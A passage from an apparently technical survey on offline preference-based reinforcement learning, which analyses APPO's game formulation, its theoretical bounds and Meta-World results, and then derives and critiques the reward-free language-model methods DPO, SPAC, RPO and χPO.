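| (X, a) from 4 to 2; (Start, a) from 3 to 1.5; (Start, b) from 2 to 1.5 | (X, a) from 4 to 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the third row, the player lowers a late value but not the early ones. The early rewards must then rise to keep the early Q-values unchanged, since less reward follows. In the fourth row, the player adjusts the early values too. This change incurs the smallest penalty per unit of reduction in the advantage, and it benefits the player as long as λ is below 4/3. The changes in the second and third rows benefit the player only when λ is below 1 and about 0.54, respectively. Any deterministic policy has a trajectory concentrability C_tr of 4 in this example, so none of the three changes would benefit the player if λ were above C_tr, as the theorem below requires.

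### How APPO works

APPO assumes M labelled pairs and N unlabelled pairs of trajectories, all from μ.

1. Fit r̂ to the labels. Fit a transition model P̂ for each step to the recorded transitions by maximum likelihood. Start from a policy π₁ that chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. In round t, choose the function f_t that minimises the data average in the performance difference lemma for π_t, plus λ times the ℓ1 loss between r̂ and the reward that f induces under P̂.
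3. Update the policy by exponential weights as in APPO-rollout, with f_t in place of the estimated Q-function.
4. After T rounds, return the mixture of π₁ to π_T.

Step 2 replaces three operations in APPO-rollout: running the policy, choosing a reward function and estimating a Q-function. It needs no separate Q-function estimate because f_t is already the Q-function of π_t under the reward it induces.

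The algorithm uses the model P̂ only in the penalty, to average over the next state after a recorded state and action, so it never chains predictions together. Errors in P̂ can still distort the penalty. Suppose P̂ puts the probability of reaching X after action a at 0.65 when the true probability is 0.75. The correct Q-function then induces a reward of 0.4 for (Start, a) instead of 0, and the second player incurs a penalty for a deviation it did not make.

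APPO resembles ATAC, whose second player also picks a Q-function that lowers the policy's advantage. ATAC receives the reward of every step and penalises the squared Bellman error at single steps. APPO sums the errors along each trajectory and penalises only the difference between two trajectories' sums, because trajectory comparisons provide no finer information.

In their conference slides, Kang and Oh describe the result as a single unconstrained optimisation problem, which is true of the second player's problem within a round. The policy changes from round to round, so the learner solves a sequence of such problems.

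### Theorem 4.1 and its assumptions

With a suitable step size η and λ slightly above C_tr, Theorem 4.1 bounds the sub-optimality, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times the sum of

- C_tr · κ · √(H · log(|𝓡|/δ) / M), from the labels;
- R · H · √(max{H · T · log(H|𝓕|/δ), log(H|𝒫|/δ)} / N), from the unlabelled data;
- R · H · √(log |𝒜| / T), from the policy updates.

Here 𝓡, 𝒫 and 𝓕 are the classes of reward functions, transition models and Q-functions, and 𝒜 is the set of actions.

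The proof uses the same decomposition as the proof for APPO-rollout, but it compares the second player's choice f_t with the Q-function of π_t under the true reward r⋆, where the earlier proof compares the reward player's choice with r⋆ itself. The second player could have chosen this Q-function, which induces exactly r⋆, so f_t must score at least as well on the player's objective. The induced rewards need not belong to 𝓡. In the example, the change in the second row gives a reward of −1, which a class of non-negative rewards would exclude.

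The theorem first assumes that 𝓡 contains the true reward of every step and that all returns lie between 0 and R. This is the usual realizability assumption, but stricter than FREEHAND's because the return must be a sum of step rewards. If people reward a property of the whole trajectory, such as visiting two places in either order, the state must include the relevant history for the Bellman equation to apply.

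𝒫 must also contain the true transition probabilities, as in FREEHAND-transition. This requirement is mild in an environment with a few hundred states but demanding for a robot that sees through a camera, because a model in 𝒫 has to give the correct probability of every possible next image.

A stronger assumption, which APPO-rollout also makes, is that 𝓕 contains the Q-function of every policy under every reward function in 𝓡. A weaker condition is enough for the proof, which compares f_t only with the Q-function of π_t under r⋆. But even this condition is circular, because APPO builds its policies from functions in 𝓕, and 𝓕 must contain the Q-functions of those policies. Enlarging 𝓕 to include them creates new policies, whose Q-functions 𝓕 must also contain.

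In a small environment, 𝓕 can satisfy the condition by containing all functions with values between 0 and R. The condition can also hold when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, because every policy's Q-function is then linear in the same features. For neural networks, there is no practical way to check it.

The coverage assumption is that C_tr is finite for the optimal policy. The lower bound of Zhan and colleagues shows that some condition on whole trajectories is necessary in the worst case. As with APPO-rollout, the proof works for any other target policy with finite C_tr.

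Finally, the theorem guarantees that a good λ exists but does not provide a way to choose it, because the designer must set λ above C_tr without knowing C_tr. The dynamics cancel from the ratio of trajectory probabilities, leaving the product, over all steps, of the target policy's action probability divided by μ's. Estimating this product requires knowing the policy that the algorithm is supposed to find. The designer also cannot try several values of λ and keep the one with the highest true return, because the learner never observes that return.

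### How much data the theorem requires

Setting each of the three terms to order ε gives the sample sizes. The policy updates need

T of order R² · H² · log |𝒜| / ε²

rounds. The number of labelled pairs is of the same order as for APPO-rollout, and so grows with C_tr²/ε². The term for the unlabelled data contains T, so substituting the number of rounds gives an N of order

R⁴ · H⁵ · log |𝒜| · log(H|𝓕|/δ) / ε⁴,

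or R² · H² · log(H|𝒫|/δ) / ε² if that is larger.

T appears in this term because APPO uses the same recorded data in every round. By round t, the policy depends on those data, so an average over them is no longer an unbiased check of that policy. The proof therefore requires the averages to be accurate for every policy the algorithm could produce. Each policy is determined by up to T functions from 𝓕, so there are at most |𝓕|^T of them for each step, and the logarithm of that bound is T · log |𝓕|. Using a fresh batch of trajectories in every round would avoid the problem but would not save data, because each batch would need about R² · H³ · log |𝓕| / ε² pairs, and T batches add up to the same total.

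The earlier example, with 10 steps and a target error of 0.1, takes about 14,000 rounds. If 𝓕 contains a million functions and δ = 0.05, the number of unlabelled pairs is about 26 billion, ignoring the constant. Halving the target error multiplies that number by 16.

Kang and Oh give the corresponding requirement for FREEHAND-transition as C_P² · R² · H² · log(H|𝒫|/δ) / ε², where C_P is the coverage coefficient for the dynamics. With a million transition models, this is about 190,000 · C_P² trajectories, and halving the error only quadruples this number. They acknowledge that their own bound for unlabelled data is looser and describe this as a trade-off for having an algorithm that can be run.

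#### A missing factor of λ

APPO's printed bound appears better than FREEHAND-transition's in that its term for unlabelled data contains no coverage coefficient. The coefficient is missing because Lemma D.2 in APPO's proof omits the factor λ from the transition error, just as the proof for APPO-rollout omits it from the sampling error of the ℓ1 loss.

Restoring λ adds a factor of C_tr to both errors, so the number of unlabelled pairs grows by C_tr². The part due to unknown dynamics becomes

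C_tr · R · H · √(log(H|𝒫|/δ) / N),

which is FREEHAND-transition's term with C_tr in place of C_P. Because C_P concerns single state-action pairs, it can be far smaller than C_tr in long episodes. The correction doesn't change the dependence on ε.

#### Does APPO match FREEHAND on labels?

Like APPO-rollout's bound, APPO's bound for labelled data matches the one Zhan and colleagues give for FREEHAND in κ, H and ε, but not in coverage. FREEHAND's coverage factor is C_r², which is at most C_tr, whereas APPO's is C_tr². Kang and Oh nevertheless state in both the paper and the slides that the bounds match. The factor H is the same because FREEHAND's single reward class covers whole trajectories and so corresponds to H copies of 𝓡.

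The proof in Appendix D uses only C_tr, but one can work out what changes with a ratio of reward errors in its place, which the analysis also allows. The error of r̂ on the target policy then contributes C_r · ε_r, where ε_r is the root-mean-square error of r̂ in return differences. The second player's contribution is λ · ε_r, as before, but λ only has to exceed

C_abs = the largest value of Δ(π_tar, r̂ − r) / D(r, r̂),

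where Δ is the advantage over μ, D is the ℓ1 loss and r ranges over the rewards that the second player can induce. The number of labels then grows with (C_r + C_abs)².

C_r divides by a root-mean-square difference and C_abs by a mean absolute difference. They are close when errors are spread over many steps and far apart when an error concerns one rare behaviour. The table gives the factor that multiplies κ² · H · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε² in two cases. The first is the earlier 20-step example with additive rewards and coin-tossing data. In the second, the target policy always follows a behaviour that makes up 1% of the data, and r̂ may be wrong only about that behaviour.

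| | 20 steps, additive rewards | One behaviour with a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND, C_r² | 10 | 50 |
| APPO with error ratios, (C_r + C_abs)² | 51 | 3,300 |
| APPO with density ratios, (√C_tr + C_tr)² | 1.1 trillion | 12,100 |

With error ratios, the claimed match is therefore reasonable in the first case, where the bounds differ by a factor of 5, but not in the second, where APPO's bound requires about 65 times as many labels.

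A restricted reward class also helps APPO less than it helps FREEHAND. If 𝓡 contains only functions of a few features, FREEHAND's reward player must choose from that class, which can make C_r small. APPO's second player can induce any reward that some function in 𝓕 produces, so C_abs depends on 𝓕 and the dynamics as well.

### What "computationally efficient" means here

In each round, APPO solves two optimisation problems, one to find f_t and one to update the policy. Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient because deep learning routinely handles problems of this kind. With neural networks, both problems are non-convex. As with APPO-rollout, the theorem assumes that the learner solves them exactly, and no result bounds the time this takes.

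APPO runs in polynomial time when 𝓕 contains all bounded functions on a small set of states. For a fixed policy and a fixed P̂, the induced reward is linear in f, so the second player's objective is a linear function plus an average of absolute values of linear functions, and minimising it is a linear programme. The policy update is an explicit formula, and the number of rounds is polynomial in the relevant parameters. FREEHAND-transition lacks this polynomial-time property even in this setting, because a policy's value is not jointly convex in the transition models of all steps.

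The explicit policy update is hard to use in large state spaces because the policy in round t depends on the sum of all earlier functions f₁ to f_{t−1}. In the numerical example above, this would require storing up to 14,000 networks. The usual solution is to train a single policy network to approximate the update.

### How the neural version departs from the theory

The version that Kang and Oh test keeps the structure of the game but changes most of its parts.

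| Algorithm in the theorem | Neural version |
|---|---|
| Whole episodes of H steps | Segments of 25 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 |
| Average over next states under P̂ | The next state in the recording |
| One function f_t, fully optimised in each round | Two Q-networks and a separate value network, updated by gradient steps |
| Exponential-weights update | Gradient steps on a policy network, with an entropy term |
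| Mixture of all policies | The current policy |
| λ above C_tr on the ℓ1 loss | Weight of 0.03 on the advantage |

Using the recorded next state removes the need for a transition model. This introduces no error in a deterministic environment. With random dynamics, the noise does not average out because the loss takes absolute values before averaging. In the two-step example, the correct Q-function gives (Start, a) a value of 3. The induced reward is −1 if the recorded next state is X, which is worth 4, and 3 if it is Y, which is worth 0. The average is the correct reward of 0, but the ℓ1 loss for the correct Q-function is about 1.9 instead of 0, which is more than the loss for any of the second player's deviations in the table.

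The two Q-networks add a source of pessimism that the theorem does not include. The value network learns to predict the lower of their two estimates, a standard way to reduce overestimation. If the neural version avoids bad actions, the cause could be this technique, the game or both.

The neural version moves λ from the ℓ1 loss to the advantage term, so its weight of 0.03 corresponds to a λ of 1/0.03, or about 33, in the theorem's notation. The neural loss also averages the advantage over single transitions instead of summing it over the episode, so for a 25-step episode the equivalent λ is about 830.

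This is still a low limit for a density ratio. Over 25 steps, a C_tr of 830 allows each action of the target policy to be only about 31% more likely than in the data. A robot policy that has settled on a narrow range of movements will usually exceed that limit. The guarantee could apply to these experiments only if the error ratio is much smaller than the density ratio.

### Results on Meta-World

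Kang and Oh tested the neural version on Meta-World's simulated robot tasks, using datasets that Choi and colleagues published in 2024. The datasets contain the recorded experience of agents that had reached a success rate of about 50%. They avoid a problem with many offline benchmarks, where an algorithm can do well even with random rewards because it stays close to good data. On these datasets, algorithms fail when the rewards are random or constant.

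A program generated each label by comparing the true rewards of two random 25-step segments. It labeled the segment with the higher reward as preferred, or labeled the pair a tie if the rewards differed by at most 12.5. These labels contain no mistakes, so they do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The main baseline fits the same reward model and then applies implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm without an adversary. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The last column shows results for IQL with the true rewards.

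| Task | APPO, 500 labels | Baseline, 500 labels | APPO, 1,000 labels | Baseline, 1,000 labels | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 53.5 | 10.1 | 59.0 | 8.5 | 88.3 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 64.3 | 0.3 | 63.0 | 0.5 | 56.3 |
| dial-turn | 81.0 | 61.4 | 81.4 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| box-close | 18.2 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 27.0 | 93.4 |
| drawer-open | 87.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
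| lever-pull | 75.8 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 89.0 | 98.5 |
| sweep-into | 24.1 | 28.4 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 78.8 |
| sweep | 26.8 | 87.0 | 17.4 | 87.5 | 98.3 |

The experiments also include Preference Transformer, which uses a reward model that can depend on the history; DPPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons; and IPL, which learns Q-functions without a separate reward model. Among all five methods, APPO has the best average rank, 2.125 against 2.316 for the baseline. This is a total difference of three rank places over 16 combinations of task and label count. Compared directly, APPO and the baseline each win eight of the 16. APPO's average success rate is 55%, and the baseline's is 50%.

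The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. On button-press-topdown with 500 labels, APPO reaches 53.5% and the next best method, IPL, reaches 34.7%, although both results have a standard deviation of about 14 points. On sweep, APPO reaches only 26.8%, compared with 87.0% for the baseline, and doubling the number of labels doesn't help.

Both methods train the same kind of reward model in the same way, so a poor r̂ is unlikely to explain APPO's failure on sweep. The baseline almost never succeeds on button-press-topdown-wall, where APPO does well. Which method makes better use of the fitted reward therefore depends on the task.

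On dial-turn and button-press-topdown-wall, APPO has a higher average than IQL with the true rewards. Better knowledge of the reward can't explain this, so some of APPO's advantage there must come from other differences in how the two algorithms train a policy. The comparison with the baseline therefore does not isolate the effect of the second player.

A more direct test is to vary the weight on the advantage term, since a weight of zero removes the adversary. Kang and Oh tried weights of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on three tasks with 1,000 labels. They report that APPO learns over a wide range of weights and that tuning improves its performance and stability. Tuning this way requires success rates, which a real offline learner wouldn't have. However, Kang and Oh used the same weight, 0.03, for all tasks in the table.

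As the number of labels varied from 100 to 2,000, APPO's results varied about as much as the baseline's. With 1,000 labels and datasets of different sizes, APPO's success rate changed gradually while the baseline's fluctuated. A second set of experiments used recordings from a mixture of expert, partly random and fully random policies. On dial-turn with 500 labels, APPO succeeded in 32% of attempts and the baseline in 16%, with standard deviations of about 13 percentage points.

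### Evidence from other papers

There is little independent evidence on APPO. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* cites it as a provably efficient method but compares its own algorithm, FB-PbRL, with DPPO and four other methods, not with APPO. On the button-press-topdown task with human labels, FB-PbRL succeeds in 71.2% of attempts, LiRE (the method of Choi and colleagues) in 70.0%, and DPPO in 50.4%. In Kang and Oh's table, DPPO succeeds in only 3.9% of attempts on the task of the same name with 500 synthetic labels. Because DPPO's results differ so much between the two papers, APPO's 53.5% can't be ranked against the scores in the later paper.

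*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same weakness in r̂ without a second player. It gives an example with four recorded trajectories, in which the best route from state 1 to state 5 goes through state 3. The fitted reward for moving from state 4 to state 5 is 3, although the true reward is 2. A value-based method therefore chooses the route through state 4, which combines parts of two recordings and is worse than the recorded route through state 3.

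APPO's second player would correct this error only if λ is small. If the four trajectories are equally common, the overrated move occurs in a quarter of the data, and lowering its reward benefits the player only when λ is below 2. Tu and colleagues instead train the policy to imitate recorded trajectories with high estimated returns, and give the Q-function more influence as training proceeds. This makes the policy less likely to adopt combinations of recorded trajectories that look good only because of an error in r̂.

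*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to the labels. A comparison of two segments constrains only the sum of the step values in each, so many different sets of step values fit the same labels. Most methods still train the policy on the fitted value of each step.

APPO avoids this problem in its ℓ1 loss, which uses r̂ only through sums over segments and so doesn't depend on how r̂ divides a segment's reward among the steps. But its policy update still relies on the Q-function at single states and actions. PAWS avoids single-step values in both places. It gives each recorded segment a weight that grows exponentially with the segment's estimated advantage, and trains the policy to imitate the segments in proportion to their weights. Taranovic and colleagues report that PAWS consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with in simulated manipulation and locomotion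 tasks.

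## Removing the separate reward model when training language models

The neural version of APPO trains a reward model, two Q-networks, a value network and a policy. Training this many networks is practical for a simulated robot arm, but much less so when each is a language model with billions of parameters. Some methods therefore remove the reward model. Language models are the one-step case, in which a formula links each reward function to its optimal policy. The reward player can then choose a policy instead of a reward function, and one network is enough for both players.

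### Writing a reward as a ratio of two policies

Fix a prompt x and let μ be the reference model. The standard objective is the average of r(x, y) over responses y from π, minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from μ. The policy that maximises it is

π_r(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where the normaliser Z(x) is the sum of μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Solving for the reward gives

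r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / μ(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective leaves β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_r. Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π_r, which proves the formula.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. But two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels from the difference between their rewards:

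r(x, y¹) − r(x, y⁰) = β · log(π_r(y¹ | x) / μ(y¹ | x)) − β · log(π_r(y⁰ | x) / μ(y⁰ | x)).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. The term β · log Z(x) is an example of the per-prompt constant that cannot be determined from comparisons.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their fitted rewards are 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, the best policy's probabilities are about 28%, 38% and 34%. The log-ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is the reward minus log Z, which is about 1.77, so the log-ratios have the same differences as the rewards.

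Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the log-ratio into the likelihood of the labels. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the DPO loss is the average over labelled pairs of

−log σ(β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / μ(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / μ(y⁻ | x))).

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model and without generating any text. It gives the same policy as fitting r̂ by maximum likelihood over the rewards that the policy class can express, then maximising r̂ with the KL penalty. Errors in r̂ therefore affect DPO too.

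*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, which have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and which the reference model produces with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which is lowest when π(b) = 0, however the policy divides the remaining probability between a and c. One minimiser produces c, the worst response, half the time. The KL penalty used to derive this loss does not prevent this, because no label limits c's implied reward.

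### SPAC: the reward player inside the policy update

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, apply the same device to a Stackelberg game. Their method, SPAC, starts from a two-player version. For a policy π, the reward player picks the function f that minimises

Δ(π, f) + λ · L(f),

where Δ(π, f) is again the advantage of π over the reference model, and L(f) is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. The policy player leads and maximises Δ(π, f) against that reply. This is Kang and Oh's game with the likelihood penalty that they rejected because its weight has to grow with the number of labels. Ji and colleagues accept this and let λ grow as √M, where M is the number of labelled pairs.

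The two-player algorithm repeats two steps for T rounds.

1. Find the reward function f_t that minimises Δ(π_t, f) + λ · L(f).
2. Multiply each probability π_t(y | x) by exp(f_t(x, y)/η) and rescale. The result is π_{t+1}.

The algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies. Neither step suits a language model, because the first needs a separate reward model and the second needs a sum over all possible responses.

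Step 2 has the same form as the formula for π_r, with π_t in place of μ and η in place of β. So f_t(x, y) equals η · log(π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. Both parts of the reward player's objective compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Writing ℓ(y) for log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)), the two steps become a single minimisation over π of

average of η · (ℓ(y_new) − ℓ(y_ref)) − λ · average of log σ(η · (ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻))).

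Here y_new is a new response from the current policy and y_ref is one from the reference model. The first term lowers the probability of the policy's responses relative to those in the data. The second is the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference. If λ is very large and training has only one round, SPAC reduces to DPO. If λ is zero, only the first term remains, and the policy just learns to imitate the data.

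The choice of y_ref matters for the theory. The pseudocode uses the preferred response of each pair, which is better on average than a response drawn from the reference model. In the experiments, Ji and colleagues average over the preferred and rejected responses, which removes this bias if both came from the reference model.

#### The guarantee

Theorem 1 bounds SPAC's sub-optimality, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

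(C_s · κ + R) · √(log(|Π|/δ) / M) + R · √(c_KL / T).

|Π| is the number of policies in the class, and rewards lie between −R and R. C_s² is the largest factor by which a candidate reward's mean squared error in return differences grows when one of the two responses comes from the target policy instead of the reference model. It is at most the trajectory concentrability C_tr. The number of labels therefore grows at most in proportion to C_tr, as for FREEHAND, whereas APPO's bound has C_tr².

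The likelihood penalty explains this better rate. Suppose the reward player picks a function whose root-mean-square error in return differences is e. The error in evaluating the target policy is then at most C_s · e, while the penalty is at least of order λ · e²/κ², apart from sampling error. The evaluation error therefore exceeds the penalty by at most order C_s² · κ²/λ, whatever e is. Sampling error in the likelihood adds a term of order λ · log(|Π|/δ)/M. These two terms have the same order when λ is of order C_s · κ · √(M/log(|Π|/δ)), which gives the first term of the bound. The choice of λ in the printed theorem divides by κ instead of multiplying by it, because the proof drops a factor of κ² from the likelihood term. Correcting this changes λ but not the bound.

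The designer does not know C_s. Leaving it out of λ still gives a guarantee, but C_s in the bound becomes C_s² + 1.

c_KL is the average KL divergence of the target policy from the initial one. It replaces the logarithm of the number of actions, a logarithm that exceeds 1,000 for responses of 100 tokens. If the target policy always gives a response that has probability e⁻⁵⁰ under the initial policy, c_KL is 50. With R = 1, getting the last term below 0.1 then takes about 5,000 rounds, ignoring the constant.

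#### Which rewards the policy class must express

The theorem assumes that r⋆ belongs to the class of implied rewards. In round t this class consists of η · log(π/π_t) for all π in Π, so it changes whenever the policy does. It contains r⋆, up to a constant that depends on the prompt, only if Π contains the policy proportional to π_t · exp(r⋆/η). The realizability assumption must therefore hold for every policy π_t that training might reach.

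A policy class whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, with unrestricted weights, meets this condition if r⋆ is linear in the same features. Nobody can check the condition for a neural network. The condition is circular, like APPO's assumption about Q-functions, because Π must contain policies that the algorithm builds from Π.

The changing class adds little to the required sample size, though. For a given η, two policies determine each implied reward, so there are at most |Π|² implied rewards, and the logarithm of their number is at most 2 log|Π|. In APPO's bound for unlabelled data, the corresponding logarithm grows with the number of rounds.

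#### The test on Mistral-7B

In 2024 Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with pairs of responses that GPT-4 had judged. They trained in three rounds, each on a third of the data, and measured the model's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.10 |
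| DPO | 61.95 |
| SPIN, best of three rounds | 62.68 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 63.05 |
| SPAC, round 2 | 64.35 |
| SPAC, round 3 | 64.47 |

SPIN is an imitation method close to SPAC with λ = 0. Nearly three quarters of SPAC's final lead over DPO comes from two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and the mathematics test GSM8K. All the results come from one random seed. The benchmarks mostly have known correct answers, so they do not measure the return that the theorem is about.

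The trained version also differs from the analysed one. Because a λ of order √M made training numerically unstable, Ji and colleagues set λ = 1 and passed the first term z of the loss through the function log(1 + e^z). This function keeps the loss from falling without limit as the policy's own responses become less likely, and the adversary's influence fades once they are unlikely enough. The theorem does not cover this loss, and with three rounds the last term of the theorem's bound is above R unless c_KL is below about 3. The table also has no row for three rounds of DPO on the same schedule, so part of the gain may come from updating the reference policy between rounds.

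### RPO: swapping the order of play

Liu and colleagues remove the reward player in one step instead of over many rounds. Their objective is

max over π, min over r, of J(π, r) − J(π_base, r) − β · KL(π, μ) + λ · L(r),

where π_base is a baseline policy and KL(π, μ) is the average divergence of π from μ. Zhan and colleagues had suggested a similar objective without bounding its sub-optimality. The policy player's payoff includes the likelihood term here, so this game is zero-sum, unlike SPAC's.

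Suppose for now that the reward player can move first without changing the solution. The derivation then takes three steps.

1. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_r, and it earns an average of β · log Z(x).
2. The reward player is left to minimise the average of β · log Z(x) − r(x, y_base), plus λ · L(r), where y_base is a response from the baseline.
3. Writing r as a log-ratio turns the first part into −β · log(π_r(y_base | x) / μ(y_base | x)), because the normaliser cancels. Since μ is fixed, the problem is to minimise over π

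β · average of −log π(y_base | x) + λ · DPO loss.

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains a model to imitate given responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. In the example with a, b and c, the imitation term adds −log π(a) to the loss, so the policy now always gives a.

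#### When the swap is valid

The zero-sum objective is concave in π because it is linear apart from the KL penalty. The policy player may choose any policy that gives only responses μ could give. The theorem requires the class of reward functions to be compact and to have a property close to convexity. For any two reward functions in the class and any weighting of them, the class must contain a third that, against every policy, does at least as well for the reward player as the weighted average of the two objectives. Under these conditions, the KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward function unique, and the policy from the swapped game also solves the original one.

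Without convexity, the swapped game becomes the value-centric pessimism described earlier. In that example, response X is worth 2 under r₁ and 0.9 under r₂, while Y is worth 0 and 1. If the class contains only these two functions, the policy answers Y, which is worth nothing if r₁ is correct. If the class also contains all weighted averages of r₁ and r₂, the reward player picks one under which X and Y are nearly equal. Leaving aside the KL and likelihood terms, the policy then answers X about 48% of the time, for an expected value of about 0.95 under either function.

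Linear rewards with fixed features form a convex class, but the functions that a neural network of a given size can represent generally do not, because averaging two networks can require a larger one. Liu and colleagues also mention the class of all Lipschitz functions, those whose slope stays below a limit, as convex. That class is so large that the logarithm of its complexity grows at least as fast as M, and their bound does not shrink with more labels. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO with an imitation term can fail without convexity even when the data cover the target policy. This is consistent with the proof for RPO, but it means the guarantee does not extend to language models as people train them.

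#### The bound and the results

With β = 1/√M and λ growing as √M, the sub-optimality is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

((1 + e^R)² · (C_r² + 1) · √(log(N_R/δ)) + KL(π_tar, μ)) / √M.

C_r is FREEHAND's coverage coefficient relative to the chosen baseline, and N_R is the covering number of the reward class, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. The factor (1 + e^R)² is e^R times κ. At R = 5, it is about 22,000, while κ is about 150. The coverage factor is squared because λ does not depend on C_r, as with an untuned λ in SPAC.

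Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using the same settings except for RPO's added term. GPT-4 compared answers to 150 held-out prompts. It also graded both models on MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's. The AlpacaEval results are corrected for length.

| | RPO, Mistral | DPO, Mistral | RPO, Gemma | DPO, Gemma |
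|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other method | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

RPO is ahead in every comparison, but the margins are small. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 percentage points, so neither head-to-head result is clearly different from 50%. Liu and colleagues also show that the preferred responses keep a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, which they interpret as a sign of less overoptimisation. The imitation term maximises that probability, so the result confirms that the term works as designed but is weak evidence about the quality of new responses.

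#### Reversing the reward player's sign

Optimism may suit an online learner better than pessimism. If the reward player raises the policy's value as far as the labels allow, the policy produces responses that might be good, and new labels then show whether they are. The same derivation gives the DPO loss with the imitation term subtracted, so training pushes the policy away from the baseline's responses. Value-incentivized preference optimization, by Cen and colleagues (2024), subtracts this term for optimism online and adds it for pessimism offline.

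Huang and colleagues call it surprising that the offline objective fails without convexity, because a 2024 paper by Xie and others gives guarantees without that condition for an online counterpart that negates the imitation term. The order of play may explain the difference. Negating the term makes both players maximise, and two maximisations give the same result in either order.

### Changing the regulariser instead of adding an adversary

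Huang and colleagues argue that offline training needs no second player if the policy pays the right penalty for leaving the reference model. Their penalty is based on

C_avg(π) = average of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over responses from π,

which is one plus twice the χ² (chi-squared) divergence in their notation. It is never larger than the highest ratio, C_tr, and reacts much more strongly than the KL divergence to rare responses. In the earlier example of a response whose probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but C_avg is about 101.

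This penalty limits the damage from errors in r̂. Let ε_r again be the root-mean-square error of r̂ in return differences on pairs from μ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, r̂ misjudges the advantage of any policy over μ by at most

√(C_avg(π)) · ε_r ≤ β · C_avg(π) + ε_r²/(4β).

The last term is the same for all policies. Subtracting β · C_avg(π) from the fitted advantage therefore gives a lower estimate of the true advantage, up to a constant that does not affect the choice of policy. Maximising this estimate is a form of pessimism in which nobody has to search for the worst reward. Applying the inequality to the learned policy and the target policy bounds the sub-optimality by

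√(C_avg(π_tar)) · ε_r + β · C_avg(π_tar) + ε_r²/(4β).

With β = ε_r / (2√(C_avg(π_tar))), the bound totals 2√(C_avg(π_tar)) · ε_r. It depends on how well the data cover the target policy and doesn't require them to cover other policies. DPO lacks this property, and the number of labels it needs can grow with the largest C_avg in the policy class.

To avoid fitting r̂ separately, Huang and colleagues adapt the log-ratio device. The χ² penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the reward is then no longer a function of the policy. They add a KL penalty to rule this out, which gives

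r(x, y) = β · φ(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt, with φ(z) = z + log z.

The resulting algorithm, χPO, replaces log z with φ(z) = z + log z in the DPO loss and clips large reward differences. When the penalty is light, the extra z greatly lowers the limit on π(y | x) / μ(y | x) for the best policy. For rewards between 0 and 5 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from 5 × 10²¹ to about 51, up to a constant factor.

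Theorem 3.1 of the paper bounds χPO's sub-optimality by a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C_avg(π_tar) · log(|Π|/δ) / M),

if β is tuned to the target policy. V is a limit on the difference between two implied rewards, and it is at least R. The policy class must contain the best policy for r⋆ under the mixed penalty, but it need not be convex. Because μ stays fixed, this is a single condition, unlike SPAC's, which has to hold again in each round.

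Like the games, χPO has the weakness of needing tuning. Without knowing C_avg(π_tar), one can choose β so that the bound holds for all target policies at once, but the bound then depends on C_avg instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from the data.

C_avg also does not depend on the structure of the reward. If the steps in the earlier 20-step example with additive rewards are the tokens of one response, the target policy's C_avg is about a million, although FREEHAND's C_r² is only 10. SPAC's C_s² is also close to 10, because a reward player restricted to additive functions cannot single out one response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not appear to work with tighter coverage measures of this kind.

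### Adversaries that change the data

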